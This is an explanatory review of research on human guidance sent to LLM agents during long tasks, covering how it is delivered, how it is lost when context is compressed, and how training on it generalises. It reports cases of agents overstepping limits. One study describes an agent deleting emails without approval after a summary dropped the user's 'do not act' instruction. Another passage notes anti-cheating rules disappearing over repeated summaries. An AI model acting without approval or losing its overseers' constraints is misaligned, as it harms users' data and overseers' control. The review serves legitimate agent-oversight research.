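# Mid-episode human guidance as a training signal for LLM agents: what it teaches and how it generalises

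## What is mid-episode guidance, and what could it mean for it to generalise?

Mid-episode guidance is advice that a person sends to an AI agent while the agent is still working on a task. An agent here is a language model that does a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the result. An episode is one run on one task, from first instruction to finish. The advice is meant first to rescue the current task. Developers can also keep the record of the episode, including the advice, and train a model on it, so that a later agent might act well without a person guiding it. How well this works is an open question, partly because people define success in several different ways.

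*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) set agents 20 tasks drawn from AI research papers and reported some of the failures. In one, an agent had about 21 hours left and was training a model in a run that needed about 10. It wrote that progress was slow and that it should "consider trying a third, simpler approach that might train faster", then killed the run, which made the result worse. If a person had been watching, they might have written a little earlier, "The run needs ten hours and you have twenty-one. Leave it alone and check again later." The agent would have read this message alongside the latest progress report, and might well have used the environment's "sleep" command instead of "kill".

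People commonly step in like this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes usage data from the AI company Anthropic, in which experienced users of its coding agent let it run and intervene when something goes wrong. Even these users intervene in fewer than one in ten steps.

### The agent loop

In Wu and colleagues' environment, an episode begins when the agent receives a task description as its first observation. The agent writes its reasoning and then a tool call. The environment runs the call and returns the result as the next observation. This repeats until the agent calls a "finish" action. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on the same kind of loop, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

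The fullest study of training on guided episodes comes from an overlapping team. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction As Intelligence Part2*, write the record of an episode as

τ = {o₀, (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T)}

where each a is an action and each o an observation. This record is the trajectory. The context is the text that the model can see when it chooses its next action, and in a long episode it is shorter than the trajectory: once the text passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), their system replaced the older half with a summary. Their method, APOLLO, puts a person's message into the context by attaching it to the agent's next observation.

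The model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. It is written π_θ(a | c), where a is the action, c is the context and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Changing either c or θ can change the model's behaviour. A message from a person changes only c, whereas training changes θ, and that change remains when the next episode starts with an empty record.

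### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

Researchers call the first kind of change in-context learning and the second in-weight learning. In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had people without technical training teach robots through a chat window. They call the two kinds of change fast and slow adaptation. Fast adaptation takes effect at the next reply but lasts only while the user's words still fit in the context. Slow adaptation lasts, but it needs a round of training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares in-context learning to an open-book exam and in-weight learning to a closed-book exam.

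A model can generalise differently from the same information depending on whether it appears in the training data or in the context. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini on sentences about invented celebrities that always put the name before the description. When they then gave the model a description and tested whether it could pick out the name, it scored close to zero. It scored close to the maximum when all the sentences were in its context instead. Training worked about as well once the researchers added inferences, including reversals, that a model had drawn from the sentences in context.

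Ghosh and colleagues found a smaller gap when they taught invented grammars to 18 open models of up to 13 billion weights. Training beat in-context learning on new strings from the grammar taught. On other grammars, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the grammar resembled the original. The researchers suspect that earlier comparisons disagreed because of uneven set-ups, such as training a model too little or testing it on material it had already seen.

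Neither experiment involves an agent or a person's advice, but both bear on the case of the abandoned training run. An agent that waits because a message in its context tells it to has learned to wait in the open-book sense. A model trained on a record of that episode may or may not learn to wait in the closed-book sense.

### Two ways to change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given text by adjusting its weights to reduce the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. A token with a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token with a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6, so the tokens the model found least likely tend to affect the weights most. For an agent, the text is a trajectory, which contains both the agent's actions and the environment's replies. Developers usually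 want the model to learn the actions without learning to predict the replies, so they compute the loss on the actions only. The method is called behaviour cloning if human experts produced the trajectories, and rejection sampling fine-tuning if a model produced them and the developers kept only the good ones. The loss does not depend on whether an action was good, so training also makes the model more likely to repeat any bad actions left in the training target.

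Reinforcement learning from final outcomes needs no example answer. The model attempts the task several times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), every token in an attempt receives the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the average score of its group. If one attempt in eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, each token in the successful attempt gets +0.875 and each token in the others gets −0.125. This credit does not show which of several hundred actions made the difference. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all the attempts score zero, the credit is zero everywhere and learning stalls.

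### Why long tasks strain both

Fu and colleagues built APOLLO because neither method works well for tasks that last days. Behaviour cloning requires an expert to record every action, and someone must then reconstruct the reasoning behind each one. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) also calls the cost of human annotation for long tasks prohibitive, and instead uses chains of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that software projects already keep on file.

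An agent trained only on outcomes learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it has a 1 per cent chance of completing a 30-hour task, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about 92 per cent of the time, and those 240 hours of running will leave its weights unchanged. Benchmark scores from 2025 suggest that this was a realistic worry for that year's models. On a scale where the reference solution earns about 80 points, GLM-4.5, the open model that Fu and colleagues went on to train, averaged 3.33 on tasks that involve building a workflow around a model and zero on tasks that involve designing a reward. Stronger models run into this problem on harder tasks, but any given model will almost never complete some tasks.

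Guidance is a compromise between the two. The person does not perform the task or watch every step, but the episode still ends better than it would have without their help. APOLLO used two annotators, who chose when to check on the agent, perhaps every ten minutes while it was writing a training script and every six hours once training was running. Single episodes lasted more than 30 hours, including time when the annotators were asleep.

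### How guidance differs from other signals

A demonstration is complete before the learner does anything. It contains every step, but in situations that the expert reached, and a learner that makes its own mistakes will soon find itself in others. A reward arrives when the episode is over and consists of a number. Preference ratings also come after the fact: people rank finished outputs, and developers train a second model on the rankings to supply the reward. Guidance arrives while there is still something to save, and it concerns a situation that an agent actually got into. (This need not be the agent under training. APOLLO's annotators advised Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers then trained GLM-4.5 on the record.)

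Messages vary widely in content. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, cites work that sorts language feedback into three types: evaluative ("that was wrong"), imperative ("you should have carried over the tens term") and descriptive, which covers any relevant information about the task. Human teachers mostly mix the three types.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, calculate how the type of feedback affects the difficulty of learning. In their example, a learner must find a hidden sequence of L correct reasoning steps, with |S| candidates for each step. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier ones still leaves the value of the next one uncertain. If the learner is told only whether the whole sequence is right, difficulty grows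 as |S|^L. It falls to |S| × L if the feedback identifies the first mistake, to L if it corrects that mistake, and to a constant if it shows the full answer. With ten candidates for each of five steps, these difficulties are on the order of 100,000, 50, 5 and 1.

"Leave the run alone" corrects a first mistake, so the result explains why a few messages could accomplish what thousands of scored attempts might not. But the calculation concerns one fixed problem, solved in context, and a signal's efficiency on one task is a poor guide to what it teaches for other tasks. The full answer is the most efficient signal by this measure, but a learner could copy it without learning anything about the next problem.

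### Four outcomes that need four tests

Suppose the onlooker's message works, the training run finishes, and developers train a model on the record. A later claim that the guidance "helped" or "generalised" could refer to any of four outcomes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Outcome | Task in the test | Guidance during the test? | What to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair: the episode goes better | The one in progress | Yes | The same episode, continued from the same point with and without the message |
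| Retention: the agent later does the same task alone | The same task, restarted | No | A model trained on guided episodes and one trained on unguided episodes of that task |
| Transfer: the agent does better on other tasks | New tasks | No | The same two models |
| Teachability: the model makes better use of corrections | New tasks | Yes | The models before and after training, on episodes where the first attempt failed |

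Repair needs to be tested because even correct advice can make an episode worse. Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hint containing the reference solution at the start of each task. Its score on loss design rose from 12.98 to 22.65, but its average over all the tasks fell from 24.01 to 13.88, because the agent tried to reproduce solutions that it could not code correctly. Comparing advised episodes with unadvised ones is not a fair test, since people tend to step in when things are going badly. A better test would continue an episode from the same point with and without the advice. The environment used in *InnovatorBench* would make this possible, because it can save a snapshot of an episode and resume from it along several branches.

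The concern with retention is that the trained model may still depend on the advice. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (2023) trained small agents in a simulated grid world with automatically generated comments. It found that feedback during training was usually sufficient, but that in some cases it helped only if the agent also received it at test time. Two newer methods aim at retention directly, without live human advice. *InT* (2026) fine-tunes a model on reasoning attempts that contain model-written corrections, so that it will produce similar corrections when no reference solution is available. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) uses recorded actions as a plan to get an agent past points where it would otherwise be stuck, then trains the unguided model on the result. A model that succeeds on the original task may still have only memorised one route through it.

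When most people say that training generalises, they mean transfer to new tasks, and this is where the choice of comparison matters most. A model trained on a stronger model's trajectories will probably improve whether or not a person took part, so beating the untrained model is weak evidence that the guidance helped. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained a model on episodes without human interaction. They trained on 18 tasks and tested on 20 different ones, but ten of the training tasks came from the same background papers as tasks in the test. The test therefore largely measures near transfer, to tasks that resemble the training set. Far transfer, to tasks that don't resemble it, is a stronger claim. Transfer can also be tested without changing the model's weights. *TellOnce* (2026) turns users' corrections into written rules, freezes the rules, and measures the agent on new tasks with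 no further corrections.

Teachability is easy to confuse with transfer. Liang and colleagues define it as the average number of human inputs a robot needs before it succeeds. That number falls when the model responds better to correction, but also when it gets more tasks right at the first attempt. They therefore report success on the first turn separately from success after two or more turns, and a different training method did best on each measure. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) explicitly trains a model to use corrections. A student model and a teacher exchange messages until the student's answer is correct or the turns run out, and reinforcement learning adjusts the student's weights. A model could get much better at using corrections this way and still need the same correction on every new task, such as being told to wait instead of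 killing the ten-hour run.

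## How does a person's message reach an agent that is already working?

A person who wants to stop an agent from killing a training run has to reach it before it acts. But a language model can't take in new text while it is writing. It sees a new message only when the software that runs it calls it again. In APOLLO, Fu and colleagues let the person type at any time. A server holds the message, and the agent picks it up after its next action.

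### The waiting list

After each action, the agent's software sends the server the whole history of the episode, along with the newest reasoning, action, result and a time stamp. The server updates the person's screen and replies with any messages that have come in since the last exchange. The software wraps these in a tag that marks them as coming from a real user, and attaches them to the result of the action just taken. In plain terms, the algorithm runs like this:

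```
AGENT
record = [task description]
repeat until the task ends:
    if record is longer than 100,000 tokens:
        replace the older half of the steps with a summary
    action   = the model's choice, given record
    result   = what the environment returns for action
    messages = the server's reply to the latest history
    if there are messages:
        result = result + messages, tagged "real user"
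    add (action, result) to record

SERVER (both loops run at once)
loop 1: when the person sends text, add it to the waiting list
loop 2: when the agent reports, update the person's screen,
        send the agent the waiting list, then empty the list
```

The person and the agent don't wait for each other. If nobody has written anything, the agent gets its result unchanged and carries on. The tag helps the agent tell a person's instruction apart from the web pages, log files and error messages that results also contain.

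Suppose the agent with the ten-hour training run had been connected to such a server. With invented clock times, the rescue might go as follows:

- **09:00** The agent starts the run in the background and calls "sleep" for 30 minutes.
- **09:12** An annotator reads the agent's latest reasoning, sees that it is getting impatient, and sends the advice to leave the run alone. The server holds the message.
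- **09:30** The sleep ends and the environment returns a progress log. The software reports to the server, receives the message and attaches it to the log.
- **09:31** The model reads the log and the message together, and chooses a longer sleep.

If the annotator had been slightly slower and the message had reached the server at 09:31, it would have been too late to affect the next action. The software would already have collected the waiting messages, and the model would have been writing that action. If the action was "kill", the environment would have carried it out, and the agent would have received the advice to leave the run alone together with the result showing that the run had stopped. Messages also wait while the agent sleeps, so an agent that has learned to be patient is harder to reach. The published algorithm has no way to wake a sleeping agent, so a message sent five minutes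 into a six-hour sleep waits five hours and fifty-five minutes.

A more direct route is to interrupt the model's reasoning and insert the message there. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) compared this with opening a new user turn, mostly on mathematics problems. With some added guidance in the prompt, inserting the update into the reasoning worked slightly better, and both methods beat an interruption without that guidance. The small gap suggests that APOLLO does not lose much by keeping messages out of the model's reasoning, though the comparison did not include updates attached to the result of an action, which is how APOLLO delivers them.

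### What happens to advice when the record is compressed

A message that arrives in time can still be lost later, when the agent's record is compressed. APOLLO's software summarises the older half of a long record, except for the task description, which it keeps word for word. If this happens at step 80, advice given at step 20 is summarised and advice given at step 50 stays as written. The next compression will probably summarise the advice from step 50 along with the first summary, so the advice from step 20 will have been summarised twice. Fu and colleagues say their summaries preserve key knowledge, intermediate results, the state of files, and errors or reflections. Human messages are not on the list, although "key knowledge" could cover them.

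In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this danger at the same 100,000-token mark. They asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until they said so. Across 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, a scripted message prompted it to continue, without approving any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

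Across a larger set of tests, the summarising methods kept an average of 17 per cent of such instructions. Some of those tests were harsher than APOLLO's situation. Wang and colleagues usually placed the instruction in the opening message, which APOLLO never summarises, and they lengthened many of the records by joining unrelated conversations, which made a stray remark easy to drop from a summary. But they also tested constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of those.

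Summaries lose some kinds of advice more often than others, and annotators tend to give the kind that is lost more often. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined summaries of real coding sessions and found that instructions about how to work and what not to do dropped out about six times as often as specifications of what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can reread its files to find out what it was building, whereas an instruction like "leave the run alone" exists only in the context. In a separate test with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. A rule that survives one summary therefore seems to have a good chance of surviving the next, since fewer than 2 per cent of the rules would last ten rounds if every summary lost a third of what remained.

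These losses may not show up in an agent's score. Salle and colleagues found that task performance hardly changed between early and late compression for the two models with the largest context windows. A developer could therefore see a respectable score and not notice that the agent had worked without the advice for the last twenty hours.

Asking the summariser to keep such things helps only partly. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary prompt of OpenAI's Codex, which includes "constraints, or user preferences" in what to keep. When Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed specifically at constraints, the summaries of long chats still kept fewer than 40 per cent of them. Copying the constraints into a separate list and adding it back after each summary kept about 90 per cent. APOLLO could do this easily, since its server has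 a copy of every message, but the published algorithm sends each message only once.

### What the annotators see, and when they look

The APOLLO interface has a text box where an annotator can send the agent a message at any time. Annotators need to know what the agent has been doing before they can advise it, so the same screen shows its work and saves them from reading 30 hours of logs. One panel shows the trajectory, with a keyword search that jumps to a given step. Others show the latest output of every terminal on every machine, recent changes to files and the agent's web searches. The screen refreshes automatically, and a drop-down list switches between running tasks so that one person can follow several episodes.

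An eye icon beside each step opens the exact context the model received. The trajectory panel shows everything that has happened, including advice that is no longer in the agent's context. An annotator can click the icon to check whether an earlier message is still there, and send it again if it is not.

Several of the training tasks allowed 48 hours on eight GPUs, and the two annotators were loosely instructed to look whenever it would help the agent do its best. The intervals of ten minutes and six hours are only examples. Fu and colleagues do not report how often the annotators looked, how many messages they sent or how long the messages took to arrive.

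If checks are evenly spaced, a mistake goes unseen for half the interval on average, or five minutes while the agent writes a script and three hours while it waits for training. At worst, an agent that launches a faulty run just after a check wastes six hours on eight processors, or 48 processor-hours, before anyone sees it. The message then joins the waiting list. Nobody checks at night. These delays are tolerable if the mistakes that waste the most processor time happen while the agent is writing the script, when annotators check most often, but much less so if a good run goes wrong halfway through.

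Researchers could measure how much harm such delays do by inserting the same advice a fifth of the way through an episode and four fifths of the way through, in separate replays, and comparing the results. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tests web agents with simulated users, already inserts messages this way. It records a full run, replays it up to a chosen fraction of its length, inserts a user's message and lets the agent continue.

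### Three other ways to collect corrections

APOLLO's arrangement is unusual. Most human corrections of agents are recorded in one of three other ways, which differ in how late the corrections come and whose mistakes they address.

| Arrangement | What the record contains | When the correction arrives | Whose mistakes it corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting messages (APOLLO) | Actions and results, with a person's text attached to some results | After the next check and the end of the current action | Claude Sonnet 4's, although GLM-4.5 is the model in training |
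| Teaching in chat | Attempts and replies in alternation | At the end of the agent's turn | Those of the model in the conversation |
| Overriding actions | Situations, each with the reasoning and action that the person accepted or supplied | Before the action runs | Those of a recent version of the model in training |
| Harvesting from ordinary use | Users' prompts, the agent's replies and its tool calls | When the user notices, if they do | Those of whichever product the user had open |

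In a chat, the agent stops after each turn and the person answers. The people who taught robots for Liang and colleagues gave corrections this way. Each correction comes right after the attempt it concerns, so it is fairly easy to see what the person was objecting to. The person has to wait for the turn to end, but turns are usually short. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Among developers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand turns lasted longer than 55 minutes.

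Turn-taking suits that rhythm but would not suit a 30-hour episode, because an agent that stopped for approval at two in the morning would sit idle until somebody woke up. APOLLO's agent never stops for a person, so it loses no time waiting at night, but it can spend those hours doing the wrong thing.

Overriding corrects an action before it can do damage. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes this method for a model that operates computers by clicking, typing and scrolling. At each decision point, the newest version of the model proposes several actions with its reasoning. An annotator accepts one or writes a better thought and action, and the chosen action then runs in a live virtual machine. ByteDance had previously asked annotators to correct recordings of finished episodes, but found this inefficient because weaknesses appeared only after the task had failed.

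The override includes a thought as well as an action, and having the annotator write the thought on the spot helps. In a pilot for another part of the same project, ByteDance tried to add reasoning to actions after they had been recorded, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. The company then switched to asking people to think aloud as they worked.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* calls its data strictly on-policy, meaning that it comes from situations the model reached by its own actions. This is true only until the annotator first overrides the model, because after that the agent is in a situation that a person's action helped to produce. The more often the annotator steps in, the more the record resembles an ordinary demonstration. Still, the corrections concern the current model's own proposals, and ByteDance regularly replaced both the model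 and the tasks so that annotators were not correcting faults that training had already removed. APOLLO lacks this advantage because its annotators corrected Claude's mistakes, and GLM-4.5 may make different ones.

Overriding an agent requires somebody to attend to every step. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, describe the same limit in robotics. When a person has to take over the controls, each robot needs its own supervisor, and supervisors become slower and less accurate as they tire. They replaced the person with a model that stepped in only when the robot had strayed far from expert demonstrations. On one task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, the robot supervised by the model succeeded in nine attempts out of ten after almost 42 minutes of training, while the robot supervised by a person had not yet succeeded.

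Chen and colleagues suspect that the operators, by steering the robot along the most direct path, gave it too little experience of getting back to that path from elsewhere. If they are right, APOLLO's occasional checks could have a benefit besides saving labour, since an agent that nobody is watching has to deal with small mistakes itself. But the evidence is thin. The experiments covered three tasks with ten trials per measurement, and the automatic supervisor also restricted where the robot could move, which may account for much of the gain.

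### Corrections from ordinary use

Users correct agents during ordinary work, without being hired to do it. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns. In 45.7 per cent of turns, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected the work or reported a failure. About one correction in eleven therefore came while the agent was still working. These developers were early adopters who chose to publish their logs, so other users may behave differently.

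Anthropic reports similar interruption rates. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in around 9 per cent. The experienced users also let the agent act without asking permission about twice as often. That way of working is close to how APOLLO's annotators are meant to work.

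Interruptions are a poor proxy for advice, though. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, only 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 7 per cent, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in 5 per cent, the user had changed their mind. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those agents were stuck, but others may have been sensibly waiting for a long job to finish. Developers who treat every interruption as evidence of a mistake risk teaching a model the impatience that ruined the ten-hour training run.

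Interventions may also become rarer as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Finding real corrections in the logs takes work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. The model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second check rejected almost half of them. In some of the rejected cases, the model had flagged behaviour that the developer had not objected to. Human reviewers judged 93 per cent of a sample from the filtered set to be genuine. But a conversation log cannot show when a developer discards the work or fixes the code by hand without telling the agent. Paid annotators whose job is to send messages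 should leave fewer of these gaps.

Harvested corrections are also hard to reuse, because each one responds to something a particular agent did. "Don't commit yet" helps an agent that is about to commit its changes too early but would confuse one that isn't. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed recorded sessions with new agents and simulated users. When the simulated user worked from a script of the original messages, 96 per cent of the replays contained a turn in which it merely accepted the work or told the agent to continue, because nothing in the script fitted what the new agent had done. That figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers inferred what the user had wanted and had a model write new replies. Even so, a judge model scored these replies only 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real users' messages.

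This restricts who can make good use of the logs. About 69 per cent of the data in Baumann and colleagues' collection comes from Claude Code, so a developer who trains a different model on it is mostly showing that model how people responded to Claude's mistakes. A company can make better use of logs from its own product, provided that it trains on them before the next version starts making different mistakes.

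## What should annotators say, and why are they asked for general advice?

Developers can tell paid annotators what to write, but they can't control how ordinary users word their corrections. Fu and colleagues encouraged APOLLO's annotators to give advice that would also hold for other tasks. Their example is LLaMA-Factory, an open-source framework for fine-tuning language models, which needs a file named `dataset_info.json` to find and interpret each dataset. If an agent is struggling with this file, the annotator should teach it how to save data that mixes text and images in ShareGPT format, a common layout for conversations, and how to configure the file correctly by reading the framework's `readme.md`, rather than dictate the file's contents or provide a script that processes the original data.

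Fu and colleagues hope the agent will learn patterns it can use elsewhere. Any agent can open a readme without being told to, but a later agent could not produce the details in a finished file without an adviser.

### Technical and strategic errors

The annotators had to correct both technical and strategic errors. In a technical error, the agent can't get something to work, such as a dataset that fails to load in the framework. A strategic error is a bad judgement about the work as a whole, such as failing to notice that training isn't helping or that a slow script is wasting hours. The agent that killed its ten-hour run made a strategic error, because it knew how to start, monitor and stop a run but stopped this one at the wrong time.

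Annotators can give general advice about either kind. "Sleep for ten hours" would have saved that run, but "Before you stop a run, compare the time it still needs with the time you have left" would also have saved it and applies to any other run.

Fu and colleagues also let annotators supply knowledge about widely used software. Their example is that LLaMA-Factory needs the template `qwen2_vl` to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A template sets the markers that separate the turns of a conversation. Giving annotators' advice in this form seems to conflict with the guideline, which discourages ready-made answers, unless "general" means that the advice applies to many tasks rather than that it is abstract. The template name is the same for everyone who trains that model in LLaMA-Factory, while a finished `dataset_info.json` suits one dataset. The name is also hard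 to guess because it contains the version number of an older model.

Even so, the LLaMA-Factory template name is useful for few tasks. Only two of the 18 training tasks specify that model, and one of the test tasks uses a different framework, alignment-handbook, where the name is unlikely to help.

### One error at four levels of generality

Suppose an agent has 48 hours to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B on visual puzzles. It saves the puzzles in a layout of its own, and LLaMA-Factory stops with an error because it cannot find the images. An annotator could respond with any of these invented messages:

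| Message | Does it rescue this episode? | What could another task use? |
|---|---|---|
| "Replace `dataset_info.json` with the text below, and convert your data with this script." | Yes, at once, if the annotator has made no mistake | Almost nothing, since the file names and fields belong to this dataset |
| "Save the puzzles in ShareGPT format with a list of image paths, and set the template to `qwen2_vl`." | Very probably, within a few actions | The format, for other image data in LLaMA-Factory, and the template, for this model |
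| "Read LLaMA-Factory's readme to see how it expects image data, then change your files to match." | Probably, after some reading and perhaps a failed attempt | The habit of checking the readme, for any task in LLaMA-Factory |
| "Read a framework's data specification and test ten examples first." | Perhaps, if the agent sees that this applies to data it has already converted | The same habit and a cheap test, for any framework |

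APOLLO's guideline recommends something close to the message about the readme, but its template example belongs with the message before that one. The broadest message can miss problems that a narrower one would catch. An agent that tests ten examples will discover that the images don't load, but it may not discover that it has chosen the wrong template, because the run might start normally and train on badly marked text.

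An annotator could also combine levels: "Set the template to `qwen2_vl`. The readme lists the template for each model, so check there next time." This should rescue the episode quickly and state the rule. But the agent will probably type the name without opening the readme, so the record will contain the rule but no example of the agent following it. That is a drawback if developers train the model only on the agent's actions.

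### Earlier instructions to people who correct models

Researchers asked for general feedback several years before APOLLO. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers lists of steps that a language model had written for everyday goals, and asked them to describe one serious mistake in several ways. One list, for pressing the wrinkles out of a shirt, began with putting the shirt on. The feedback included an instruction to delete that step, a remark that the shirt was still on the person's body, and a warning that a hot iron burns you if you hold it against clothes you are wearing. The worker gave the warning when asked to explain the mistake to a five-year-old, a question meant to draw out the general principle.

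Workers took about two minutes per list, so general explanations can be quick to write when they need only common sense. Tandon and colleagues still call such feedback costly because annotators need careful instructions. They expect more difficulty in specialised fields such as correcting code, and APOLLO's tasks are in such a field.

In other projects, people gave specific corrections and a model generalised from them. In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023), people corrected a robot arm in their own words while it moved. GPT-4 classified each correction as high-level (about the plan or the user's preferences) or low-level (about a detail such as where to grip), then extracted whatever might be reusable. For example, when the robot tried to pick up scissors before opening the drawer they were meant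 for, the user told it to open the drawer first. The lesson to save was that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, which also applies to other tasks.

The extraction seems to have helped. On new tasks, the robot needed an average of 0 to 0.67 corrections, depending on the type of knowledge involved, compared with 1 to 1.5 when it reused saved plans unchanged. The test was small, with seven pairs of tasks and three trials of each, and the robot looked the lessons up in a memory instead of learning them in its weights.

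*Gradient Coupling* (2025) uses a similar step for agents in simulated environments, prompting a model to merge a list of specific suggestions into one "Golden Rule". If a model can do this reliably, annotators could write whatever fixes the problem fastest and leave the generalising until later. But the agent would already have acted on the specific fix, so developers would have to rerun the episode with the general rule instead to get a record of an agent following it.

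Liang and colleagues instead asked the 35 people who taught their robots to comment on how the robot behaved, and not to give technical feedback or discuss its code. This made sense for teachers who were not engineers, but it restricted their vocabulary more than the scope of their advice. For example, "Raise your paw higher" follows the instruction because it describes behaviour, but it only applies to robots with paws.

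The most successful of these teachers used fewer numbers than the rest. Many said they began with simple instructions and added detail only if the robot's response was unsatisfactory. One compared instructing the robot to talking to a toddler who knows the terms in a university physics textbook. The researchers call these observations preliminary.

### What general advice costs

General advice usually takes longer to work because the agent has to search for information that a finished answer would have provided, as in the analysis by Xu and colleagues. Reading a readme takes an agent a few minutes, which hardly matters early in a 48-hour task, but with two hours left the annotator would do better to paste in the file.

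Starting simple is also riskier in APOLLO than in a chat, because an APOLLO annotator might not look again for six hours. A typical turn in Liang and colleagues' study took about a minute, so a teacher who had been too vague soon found out and could add detail.

Models can also misunderstand general advice. Tandon and colleagues trained a model to turn the explanations for five-year-olds into exact edits. It produced the expected edit 38 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for a model that received no feedback. In a sample of 50 failures, the feedback was hard to interpret in 24 per cent and the model failed to find the faulty step in 20 per cent. One list had a person walk to the locker room twice, and a worker commented, "you can't go where you already are". The model suggested swapping the two steps instead of deleting one. When the researchers supplied feedback meant for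 a different mistake, the success rate fell to 3 per cent, about the same as with no feedback.

Current models are far more capable and would misread fewer of these comments. They could still struggle to find the mistake, since a long episode contains hundreds of actions and "check your data" does not identify any of them. Annotators can avoid this by describing the error specifically and the remedy generally, as in "LLaMA-Factory can't find your images. Read its readme to see how it expects image data."

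A broader rule may also lose the conditions that made the original advice correct. If "The run needs ten hours and you have twenty-one, so leave it alone" becomes "Never kill a training run", an agent that follows the rule will keep waiting for a run that failed in its first hour. The prompt in *Gradient Coupling* makes this more likely because it calls for a high-level, actionable and generalisable rule but not for its exceptions. An annotator can usually keep the condition in a general rule by adding a clause such as "unless the log shows an error".

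Even careful advice may apply less widely than its author thinks. *JEF-Hinter* (2025) has a model write hints from recordings of web agents at work. On a benchmark based on the workplace software ServiceNow, the hints clearly helped with tasks other than those they came from, since different tasks can share skills. Filtering and sorting, for example, both involve handling lists. On another benchmark, the gain was within noise. The study did not try hints from one benchmark on another, because the hints describe how particular software is laid out.

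Zha and colleagues had to limit when advice applied as they taught their robot to hang cups on a rack. The robot must turn an upright cup over before hanging it, but not a cup that is already upside down. Their system told the two cases apart by comparing images of the cups. This is possible when advice is stored in memory with a label. Once training has changed a model's weights, nobody can look up which situation a lesson came from, so the model has to learn any limits on the advice along with the advice itself.

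### Does general advice teach more?

Fu and colleagues compared training on guided and unguided episodes, which can show whether guidance helped but not whether the annotators' choice of general advice contributed. No published study appears to have varied the guideline while holding everything else fixed.

The nearest comparison uses programming problems and hints written in advance, with no human adviser. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model on 64 problems. Each problem came with pseudocode (an outline of the solution in near-English) in one version, only the key idea in another, and no hint in a third. The paper compared the models once each solved about 60 per cent of the training problems, which took 60 training steps with key ideas, 70 with pseudocode and 170 without hints.

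The models trained with hints did about as well as the one trained without when the researchers asked for the same solutions in another programming language or retold the problems with a new story. They did worse on different problems, even ones that called for the same family of algorithms.

This result counts against assuming that less detailed advice automatically teaches more. But we can infer little from it about APOLLO's guideline, because a key idea, though less detailed than pseudocode, still applies to only one problem. Advice like "Test ten examples first" can be reused on tasks that have nothing else in common.

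Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, draw a distinction closer to the guideline. If a model is stuck on an equation, "try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a strategy it might have found itself, whereas writing out the factors does the crucial step for it. They expect solutions that depend on the latter kind of hint to transfer poorly to attempts without hints, so they trained another model to write hints and rewarded it when the resulting solutions would still have been likely without the hints. This worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning and earlier hint-based methods. But the hints also adapted to the learner's latest mistakes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of making them more strategic.

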